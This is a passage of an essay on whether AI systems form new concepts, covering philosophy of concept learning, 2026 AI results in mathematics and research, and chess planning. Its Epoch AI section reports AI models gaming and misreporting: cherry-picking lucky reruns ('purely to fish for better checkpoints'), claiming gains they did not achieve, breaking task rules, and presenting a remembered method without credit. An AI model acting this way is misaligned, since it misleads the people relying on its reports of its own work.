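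The program went through the children's stages in the same order, but it never became able to express anything new, because its starting tools could already express the rule. Carey doubts that children learn this way. The program had only fifteen starting concepts, all relevant to number, and if it had started with everything else a child knows, the number of combinations would have grown enormously. It also learned each word separately, so knowing "one" did not help it with "seven".

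She also cites Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for over thirty years. Alex learned "three" and "four" first, then "two" and "five", then "one" and "six", and he never learned a counting list. Pepperberg taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, and later that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody showed him which quantities the new numerals stood for, but he answered correctly the first time he saw seven objects and was asked how many there were.

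Carey points out that 7 could have meant any number above six. Because Alex had no feedback, she concludes that he was not confirming a hypothesis. That conclusion seems premature, because Alex already knew six number words whose quantities went up in steps of one, and a learner that preferred simple hypotheses could have extended the pattern from that evidence alone.

Carey was replying to the philosopher Georges Rey, who says that children *possess* every concept they could ever come to use, and that development only makes some of them *manifest*, or available for thought. Carey answers that in this sense everyone agrees that "seven" is innate, because nobody denies that a child can end up with it. She wants to explain how it becomes available. But she concedes that if children are born with enough logic to define the whole numbers, bootstrapping does not increase what they can express.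 She says that researchers do not yet know how much logic children are born with.

### A small language that can express everything

Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning cannot increase what a mind can express in principle. Their reason is that a human mind can already express every possible computation, which makes it *Turing-universal*. A universal language can be tiny. Combinatory logic has just two basic symbols, K and S, which rearrange whatever follows them:

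K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

S K K returns a single input unchanged, which neither symbol does alone. By the rule for S, S K K x becomes K x (K x), which becomes x by the rule for K. Longer strings of S and K can express arithmetic, logic and any program that a computer could run. Piantadosi (2020) builds a theory of symbolic thought based on such combinations in *The Computational Origin of Representation*.

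If a concept is a computation, then it has parts, even if none of those parts is itself a concept. This is a reason to reject the claim that most concepts are primitive. Similarly, a letter in a text file is made of bits, though not of smaller letters. "Paint" may be hard to define in English because its parts are computations that English has no words for.

Fodor's later argument, the one about bachelors, applies even to concepts with parts, as Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge. They answer it by denying that having a concept is all or nothing. Suppose it takes T(c) bits of information to specify a concept *c*, and a learner has to get R(c) bits from outside before it can use *c*. Then

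degree of possession of *c* = T(c) − R(c)

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with three word processors that can display exactly the same texts but possess different amounts of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor displays the book only if somebody types all of it, so it possesses almost none of it. The second has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, so the user has to supply only their order. That takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits, and the program already possesses the rest. The third has a button for each of the book's 4,850 sentences, and their order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, which is the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 one.)

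By this measure, what Fodor called belief fixation is a kind of concept learning. If evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the learner needs one bit to select it instead of ten. Rule and Piantadosi welcome the result that concept learning is common. But it may be too common to help much in judging machines, because almost anything that makes an idea easier to bring to mind would count.

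### Solomonoff's ideal learner

One part of Fodor's case, that there is "no induction without a hypothesis space" (*Fodor on concepts*, a 2013 blog post), is hard to dispute. But the need for a hypothesis space hardly limits the learner that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964.

*Solomonoff induction* predicts the next symbol in a sequence, and its hypothesis space contains every program a universal computer can run. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more, as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's formula. The learner discards each program whose output contradicts the symbols so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

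Suppose the sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and only two programs are left. A 10-bit program alternates forever, and an 18-bit program alternates for six symbols and then prints only 1s. The learner favours 0 as the next symbol by 256 to 1 (2⁸ to 1). If the next symbol is 1, it discards the shorter program and relies on the longer one, which was already in its hypothesis space.

Suppose that a 100-bit program generates the real sequence. Its weight is 2^(−100), and the learner never discards it. Each time the learner assigns a probability of one half or less to the symbol that comes next, the total weight of the remaining programs falls by at least half. The total starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−100), so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

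A learner can therefore come to predict any computable pattern without adding to its language. Fodor's conclusion is true of this learner, but it doesn't limit which computable patterns the learner can come to predict. But nobody can build this learner, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever print another symbol.

Training changes a language model's weights, but not the family of functions that its architecture, vocabulary and context length allow. Thomas infers that training cannot correct some errors until an engineer changes the design, for example by adding external memory. But the family of programs that Solomonoff's learner uses is fixed too, and it covers every computable pattern. A fixed family is a handicap only if it lacks something the system needs, or if that thing is too hard to find. People also rely on external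 memory. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Turing modelled his machine on a mathematician with pencil and paper.

### Naming a routine

A learner with limited time cannot search every program, so it matters which programs are short. *Library learning* shortens programs by finding a recurring routine, naming it and adding the name to the language. Suppose the depot robot has ten basic commands and has written three programs, all containing the routine "lift, pause, feel, lower". It names this routine "check".

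| Program | Before | Length | After | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a parcel | scan, lift, pause, feel, lower, choose, carry | 7 | scan, check, choose, carry | 4 |
| Stack a parcel | lift, pause, feel, lower, stack | 5 | check, stack | 2 |
| Inspect a parcel | lift, pause, feel, lower, weigh, lift, pause, feel, lower, record | 10 | check, weigh, check, record | 4 |
| Definition | none | 0 | check: lift, pause, feel, lower | 5 |
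| Total | | 22 | | 15 |

Naming a routine of L commands that occurs *n* times saves n(L − 1) − (L + 1) symbols. Here that is 4 × 3 − 5 = 7. If the routine had occurred only once, naming it would have added two symbols.

The larger gain comes with the next task. Suppose the robot needs a program that checks a parcel, stacks it and checks it again. In basic commands, this program has nine symbols and is one of 10⁹ programs of that length. With "check", it has three symbols and is one of 11³ = 1,331. At a thousand programs per second, searching all the programs would take more than eleven days in the first case and less than two seconds in the second.

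Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. Such a mind could not express the nine-symbol program until it had named part of the program, so learning would increase what it could express. Fodor accepted that limits on memory can have this effect, but he thought them theoretically uninteresting. These limits seem central to AGI, because any real machine will have limited memory and time.

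DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, learns libraries in this way and builds later routines from earlier ones. In exercises with lists of numbers, it learned a routine for finding the largest number, used it to build one for finding the *n*th largest, and used the second routine to sort a list.

### Is recombination enough?

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an established style or set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of her examples is the chemist August Kekulé's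 1865 proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as open chains.

Human discoveries do not fit well with the view that only transformation produces anything really new. Charles Darwin knew that animals inherit variations and that breeders improve their stock by choosing which animals mate. After reading Thomas Malthus's argument that populations tend to outgrow their food, he realised that scarcity could have a similar selective effect in nature. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had also read Malthus, arrived at the same idea independently. Natural selection transformed biology, even though it looks like a combination of familiar ideas.

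The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transformation in general is exploration of a larger space, whose members are sets of rules. Non-Euclidean geometry, for example, seems clearly transformational because it broke a two-thousand-year-old rule, implied by Euclid's axioms, that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. But for someone searching through possible sets of axioms, changing "exactly one" to "more than one" is a small step.

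Whether a discovery counts as recombination depends on what you take its parts to be. In a universal language, even Kekulé's ring is a combination of the basic symbols. By that standard, Kekulé also only recombined what he already had, which is the complaint critics often make about AI discoveries in mathematics and science.

How much a new combination lets people do matters more. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) gives the example of group theory, which unified several older topics and led to results that would have been hard to see in any of them. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square or the steps of a clock's hour hand. The definition uses only old ideas, but a single proof about groups covers all of these cases. For example, no operation in a group of twelve operations can take exactly five repetitions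 to return to the start, because five does not divide twelve.

### Deutsch on explanations

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks* that the ability to create new explanations separates AGI from all other programs. These explanations refer to unseen mechanisms, as in Thomas's definition, and a good one is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different goddess with a different motive would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also explains why Australia has summer when Greece has winter.

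Deutsch doesn't think explanations can come from extrapolating data. For decades he saw every year begin with 19, yet he expected the year after 1999 to begin with 20 because he understood how calendars work. This example is a weak objection to Solomonoff's learner, because the shortest program that prints 1997, 1998 and 1999 probably adds one each time, so it would print 2000 next.

Thomas, who builds on Deutsch, makes the better argument that observation alone often cannot show what causes what. A standard example is a barometer, whose needle falls before a storm. You could predict storms equally well whether you believed that the falling needle causes the storm or that low air pressure causes both. But the two beliefs imply different results if you pushed the needle down by hand. Thomas counts a synthesis of old knowledge as new only if it has new implications for what-if cases like this.

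That is a good test of whether an idea is more than a rewording, but it does not show that a program searching a fixed language must fail. A program that could push the needle would soon have the evidence it needed. An AGI would also not have to be a great scientist to meet Deutsch's requirement, since he thinks ordinary children create explanations whenever they work out what adults mean.

### Four criteria for machines

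When someone claims that a machine has formed a new concept, the obvious check is whether the concept was in its training data. If it was, the machine may simply have remembered it. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. Generality cannot require historically new ideas, because most people never have one. But it plausibly requires concepts that are new to the system, because situations keep arising that no training set covers, such as one depot's trouble with bottles on a ramp. Concepts for such local situations are also easier to test for newness, since nobody can search all of a large model's training data for every paraphrase of a famous idea.

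The concept should also do more than restate what the system already had. It does so if it changes what the system predicts would happen or lets the system solve problems that previously took too much computation. "Shifting box" changed the robot's predictions and its route. "Check" changed no predictions, but it cut a search from days to seconds. If the robot had only renamed its tubes "cylinders", it would have gained nothing. Generality plausibly requires this too, because a system that could only reword its old concepts would be stuck whenever they were inadequate.

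Of the four criteria, being *reusable on new problems* is most closely connected to generality. A robot that learns only that parcel 4,071 falls off ramps has memorised a fact. If it instead learns from accidents on the ramp that boxes can shift, and then uses this concept to decide how high to stack them, the concept has become part of how it thinks. According to tsvibt, a mind possesses a new element only once it has integrated it well enough to use it. Testers need problems of a different kind to check this, because success with more boxes on more ramps could come from a narrow rule.

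It is less clear that a general system must have *retained the concept afterwards*. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, after which Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still reason and hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. It would be strange to say that he had lost his general intelligence, although his memory loss would lower his score under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives long-term memory a tenth of the total.

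A system that forgot every new concept would struggle with any work in which later ideas depend on earlier ones, as they do when a child learns to count. Thomas points out that a language model's weights typically stop changing once training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from the errors it makes in use. If it forms a useful concept during a conversation, the concept has to be stored outside the weights to last. A file of notes would be enough if the system recognised when a later problem required the concept and looked it up.

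## Do current AI systems come up with new ideas of their own?

In 2025, many writers thought AI systems did not come up with new ideas of their own. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked a scientist why models that had memorised almost everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two known facts about a symptom pointed to a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen repeated the question in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). He had joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections and we just hadn't asked for them, but by February 2025 he was less sure.

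Patel's own explanation was that models don't keep learning as they work. *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes his essay from that June, in which he calls it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs". He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, wrote that models had produced no new insight in any area of science and no theorem that anyone cared about. He called this a crux, so an important result should have changed his mind. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) argued in July 2025 that nobody had good grounds to be confident that AGI was only a few years away.

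People disagree about what current AI systems are missing. Gwern, in *ai daydreaming*, suggested that models lack anything like a person's daydreaming, a background process that keeps comparing unrelated memories and occasionally finds a link. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argued that AI has mastered finding patterns and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for *abduction*, or proposing a new hypothesis to explain something. His example was general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to go on.

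The blogger Sean Goedecke considered whether models lack big ideas because such ideas come from trying things out in the real world. He thought mathematics was the strongest counterexample, because it needs no laboratory and models had not produced interesting results there either. Mathematics is therefore a fair place to look for new ideas, and it is where the sceptical case of 2025 has weakened most. In August 2026, OpenAI released a batch of proofs that included one on quantum parallel repetition, a subject that the theorist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. Wyeth had asked for theorems that somebody cares about, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen wrote of the batch, "I deeply care about the answers to these questions."

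### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about systems of simple equations. Here is a tiny one, on a clock with five hours instead of twelve:

x − y = 1

y − z = 1

x − z = 3

Adding the first two gives x − z = 2, which contradicts the third, so at most two of the three can hold at once. When all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy. You pick a value for one variable, and each equation then allows only one value for the next variable (hence "unique"). But this method fails if a few equations conflict with the rest, because you don't know which ones to ignore.

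Khot conjectured that in the spoiled version, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is *NP-hard* when the clock has enough hours. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If the conjecture is true, even slightly beating the standard approximation is also NP-hard for many practical-sounding optimisation problems.

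To prove such a statement, you take a problem already known to be hard and translate it into equations of this kind. The translation needs a *code*, which rewrites a possible solution in a very redundant form. Each variable stands for an entry of the code, and each equation compares two entries. If the hard problem has a solution, its encoding should pass nearly all the comparisons, and if it has none, no choice of entries should pass more than a few.

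Two older codes show why this is difficult. The *Hadamard code* records whether each set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which takes 8 entries for a three-bit string. The *Long Code* records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the string, which takes 256 entries for three bits.

A *noise test* compares an entry with another whose label differs slightly. In the Long Code, the label is a question, and you can alter it by flipping its answer for a random 1% of all possible strings. The answer for the encoded string changes only 1% of the time, so a correct encoding passes 99% of the comparisons. In the Hadamard code, the label is a set of positions, and you can alter it by adding or removing each position with a probability of 1%. If the string has 500 ones, the number of ones in those positions switches between odd and even almost half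 the time, so even a correct encoding passes only about half the comparisons.

People who tried to prove the conjecture with either code got stuck, according to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). OpenAI's proof uses a new code with a tree structure. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked towards a proof since about 2009, calls it "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract quoted in *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026). This combination fails with the ordinary Hadamard code.

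### What specialists thought of the idea

Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) includes text messages that his wife, Moshkovitz, sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and that there was a lot to learn from it. She also thought that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that it used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a code based on half-spaces.

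The result itself was not in similar doubt, because it came with a version that the proof checker Lean had verified. Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the argument with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, with help from GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had picked out a few ingredients that she thought were interesting in their own right, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

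On the first night she described the code as alien and completely new, and three weeks later she called it by a name made out of two familiar things. She still presented it as the proof's innovation, so understanding it did not turn it into a mere copy. A determined sceptic could point to the name and say that the model had only recombined existing ideas. As with Kekulé's ring, that complaint would apply to most human discoveries as well.

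The model started from a great deal of human work. Khot posed the question, and other researchers built the standard method of translating hard problems through codes. In 2018 Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version, in which the best assignment satisfies just under half of the equations instead of 99%. *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) asked whether this was halfway to proving the full conjecture.

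In 2026 Minzer and two doctoral students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, proved another partial result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that they were still writing it up on September 11, when friends warned Minzer that OpenAI might be about to announce a proof of the full conjecture. Three days later they posted a 95-page paper on "4-to-1" games, where up to four values of one variable can match a single value of another. *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that they had devised a new code. OpenAI's result was stronger, but human experts in this area evidently invent codes too, so the model's contribution was of a familiar kind, even if its code was strange.

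The proof shows that "deduction" is too narrow a description of what models do in mathematics. You can't deduce a code from the statement of the conjecture. Someone has to propose one and then prove that it works, which is a lot like proposing a hypothesis and testing it. However, the proof is little evidence about whether models can explain nature from scarce observations, which was Zahavy's main example, because a mathematician can check a proposed code without waiting for an observation such as an eclipse.

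### Ideas that other people used

One would expect people to apply a useful idea elsewhere, and by May 2026 this had happened with a GPT model's refutation of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians then built a counterexample to another conjecture. Aaronson reported that month that they did almost all of the work themselves but took direct inspiration from the model's result.

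The Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture is a clearer example than Unique Games. It concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose output lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the output varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input bit must have a substantial influence on it. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that some bit always has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶. Experts had already understood the proof, and four of them had written a clear exposition. The startup used an internal Claude model inside its own research software, and Aaronson did not know how much the software had contributed. It may therefore be wrong to credit the idea to the model alone.

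The successes came from many attempts, most of which failed. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, with about three hours of heavy computing on each, and it solved roughly one in ten. That is still a remarkable rate for problems on which whole communities had spent years.

### Models that tried to invent a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested invention in a different field, machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a *post-training* method, a way to improve a language model after its main training. The benchmark was a recent technique developed by people, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips,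 a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all, contrary to the claim in the model's output.

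Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and reported the luckier results, which can make a useless method look good. If chance alone typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model properly credited earlier work in its write-up, but Owen and Bye could read in the models' reasoning that both had built on it, which is quite direct evidence of reuse.

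The low scores are weaker evidence, because Epoch picked SDPO after it had succeeded and the comparison leaves out the human ideas that failed. If a model could solve one research problem in ten, as OpenAI's did in mathematics, two independent attempts would both fail 81% of the time. So even a system that sometimes has excellent ideas would probably fail twice on one problem.

It is also unclear whether the models lacked an idea or the skill to make one work. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, it still couldn't match the paper's score. Two newer models seemed to remember SDPO from their training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reimplementation that it presented without mentioning SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Astra's score is therefore almost useless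 for judging its ability to invent.

### First attempts at real work

Epoch also gave models tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an October round tested six models on 11 tasks. Graders checked the work against a list of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment.

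One of Astra's mistakes was to misinterpret the results of a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This kind of error leads a researcher to form new beliefs that reflect a bug in the experiment rather than the models' abilities.

In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

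That last weakness could explain some of the others. If a model can generate ten research plans but can't identify the best one, it gains little by going beyond the first, so its work will look unoriginal even if the ninth plan would have been new. Hong's result therefore seems to be at least as much evidence of poor judgment as of a limited ability to generate ideas.

### Did Claude find the enzyme first?

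In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team there had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute that October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

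Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. If Mestre and Anthropic are both right, Claude did not get the finding from the Copenhagen team, but the people working with it may have told it where to look.

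Two groups can also find the same thing independently, as Darwin and Wallace did. In that case the Copenhagen group would get credit for finding it first, but the finding would still be new to Claude. Even an independent discovery would be only modest evidence of a new concept, because the agents found something that resembled a known kind of system, and as of early October nobody knew what it did. Until someone does, it is hard to say what the discovery helps predict.

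### Applying the four criteria

The cases differ in which of the four criteria for a new representation they meet.

| Case | New to the system? | More than a restatement? | Reusable on new problems? | Available later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the Unique Games proof | Very probably, since specialists did not recognise it | Yes, it settled the conjecture | Plausibly | Yes, in the published proof |
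| Idea behind the unit distance result | Probably | Yes, it refuted a conjecture | Yes, people reused it | Yes, in the published proof |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's training method | Mostly not, it drew on earlier methods | Slightly, with 15% of SDPO's gain | Not shown | Only in its write-up and code |
| GPT-6 Astra's training method | No, it apparently remembered SDPO | Little, since it partly reimplemented SDPO | Not shown | SDPO was already in its weights |
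| Claude's enzyme system | Disputed | Not yet, its function was unknown | Not yet | Yes, as a recorded finding |

Astra's training method shows that an idea that meets one criterion can be less likely to meet another. A model best retains what it learned in training, but those ideas are the least likely to be its own. An idea it forms while working on a task is more likely to be original, but it lasts only if someone saves it.

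### Is it because proofs are easy to check?

Ideas are easier to test in mathematics than in Epoch's tasks. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, and it gives the same result every time. A model can therefore try many ideas and discard the bad ones. Testing a training method takes hours of computing, and the resulting score varies by chance. If each experiment took 50 hours, Epoch's budget would cover only 60 of them, and some would have to be repeats. There is no comparable test for whether a research plan is interesting.

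Some of the evidence fits this explanation. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which collected public data up to August, found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply. A vulnerability is easy to confirm, because an attack that exploits it either works or doesn't. Mathematical discovery had sped up somewhat, though the data predate OpenAI's October release.

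But METR also found no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations, such as faster algorithms, and many of these are also easy to check, by measuring the improvement. So ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people had already found most of the easy improvements, or perhaps the labs keep theirs secret, which METR considers quite plausible.

Checking also doesn't explain where good candidates come from. There are too many possible hundred-page arguments for anyone to find a proof by generating them at random and running Lean on each. A model that succeeds in three hours must propose ideas that are far better than random, and the checker then confirms which ones work. On this view, the models may also produce new ideas in open-ended fields but fail to recognise them, which would fit what Hong found about their judgment.

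### In the model or only in the output?

The new code certainly exists in OpenAI's paper, but it is less obvious that the model ever had a concept of it. A sceptic could say that the model produced a long text that happens to define a code, and that the code became a concept only when Moshkovitz and her colleagues understood it.

The paper's disorganization gives this view some support. Moshkovitz wanted to know what the noise-test part of the construction guarantees. The claims she needed were scattered through the paper, and GPT-6 Astra had to combine them for her. A mathematician with a clear grasp of the code would probably have stated them in one place. But many mathematicians understand their ideas well and explain them badly, so intuitive judgments about prose are a poor guide to what its author understands.

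A better reason to credit the system with a representation is that it used one. To complete the proof, it had to define the code, derive its properties and apply them in later steps. Some of this may have existed only in the model's written working, like the notation that GPT-6 Astra devised for itself in games. But people also do mathematics on paper, and we don't conclude from this that they lack the concepts they write down.

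The model's success doesn't show whether its weights contain anything that corresponds to the code. OpenAI could test this by giving fresh copies of the model other problems where the code would be useful, without showing them the paper. If the copies regularly came up with the code again, the model would have a stable ability to form the concept. If they never did, the original success might have depended on one lucky line of thought.

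Rule and Piantadosi measure how far a learner possesses a concept by how little information it still needs from outside. If the model got only the problem and three hours of computing, it needed almost no information beyond the statement of the conjecture. By their measure, it already possessed most of the code before it began, and Fodor would have said that it had learned nothing. This result is odd because neither the model nor anyone else could have used the code to prove anything before those three hours. For a system with limited time, having a new idea may mostly involve finding one that it could already express in principle.

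## Does a general system have to plan?

A model that spends three hours on a proof has to find a good idea among an enormous number of bad ones. Chess programs have the same problem with moves. Programmers have built strong ones with and without planning, so chess is a good place to see what planning contributes.

People use the word "planning" for at least three things. The first is *explicit search*, in which a chess program uses the rules to generate possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. The second is a *trained policy*, which goes straight from the position to a move, though after enough training it may play much as if it had searched. The third is a plan written out in words, as when a language model, before naming a move, writes that taking the bishop would lose its queen.

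If planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes, explicit search counts. The written plan counts only if it affects the move. Whether the trained policy counts depends on what happens inside the network, and the moves alone don't reveal that.

### Chess with and without search

Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero searched far fewer, because it used a neural network to pick which moves to examine and to estimate who would win. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has a similar design, and both programs can also choose moves with the network alone, without any search.

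Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament between these versions and their own network, which never searches. To train it, they took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. It plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

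| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores each legal move | Network guides a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |

The numbers are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. With 400 simulations per move, Leela gained 566 points over its network's direct choices, which gives it an expected score of about 96% against the network alone.

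Later work with more search found a larger gap. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

The networks play well even without search, but their ratings depend on their opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, compared with 2299 in the tournament. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call such networks masters rather than grandmasters, because online ratings run high and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls. The only reported games against a person outside online play seem to be the five in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). A newer Leela network, playing without search,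 won all five against a player rated above 2100.

Memorisation cannot explain this strength, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But the networks learned from programs that plan. Stockfish searched to produce its estimates, and labelling the positions would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. Leela's network learned to imitate the moves that its own search had examined most. In both cases the planning happened before the game, much as the depot engineer could do the robot's arithmetic in advance and install the result as a rule.

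Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Leela's network by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. Since the network had already learned to imitate a search, the result doesn't show how strong a network could become without learning from a planner.

### A world model in the agent's choices

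In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to what it senses without representing the world internally. The best formal argument against him is a proof from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, and that a tester can recover that model from the agent's choices.

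Their theorem assumes a simple environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The probability of each result depends only on the current state and action, and never changes.

The agent receives its goal as an input and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest one. Richens and colleagues also assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent. They assume nothing about the agent's training or internal workings.

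Suppose a tester wants to find out from the depot robot's behaviour how likely a shifting box is to fall on the ramp. The tester offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then take ten shifting boxes up the ramp with at most *k* falls, or press a red button and then take ten up with more than *k* falls. The robot cannot influence the falls, so it should press the button for whichever result is more likely. If the real probability of a fall is 0.2, the choices look like this:

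| k | Chance of at most k falls | Chance of more than k falls | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | Red |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Green |

The tester raises *k* until the robot switches to green. Here it switches at 2, so the tester estimates the probability as 2/10, or 0.2. This estimate happens to be exact, but any probability between about 0.16 and 0.26 would have produced the same switch. With 1,000 boxes, that range would be about 0.001 wide. The tester can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, observing only which button the robot presses first.

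An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the real probability and p̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A test with N boxes has depth n = 2N + 1, because the robot presses one button and then has two subgoals for each box, the trip and its result. For p = 0.2, the largest possible errors are:

| Boxes | Depth | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
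|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.42 | No useful limit |
| 10 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.013 | 0.04 |

An agent that is reliable only over short sequences may therefore have a very rough model. But over 1,000 boxes, even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one must encode the probability to within 0.04. Rare events are an exception. If a box falls once in a thousand trips, the error limit for 1,000 boxes and δ = 0.1 is about as large as the probability, so the agent does not have to distinguish "very rarely" from "never".

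### Why one-step agents escape

The formula gives no limit when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that a better method would not help. An agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities.

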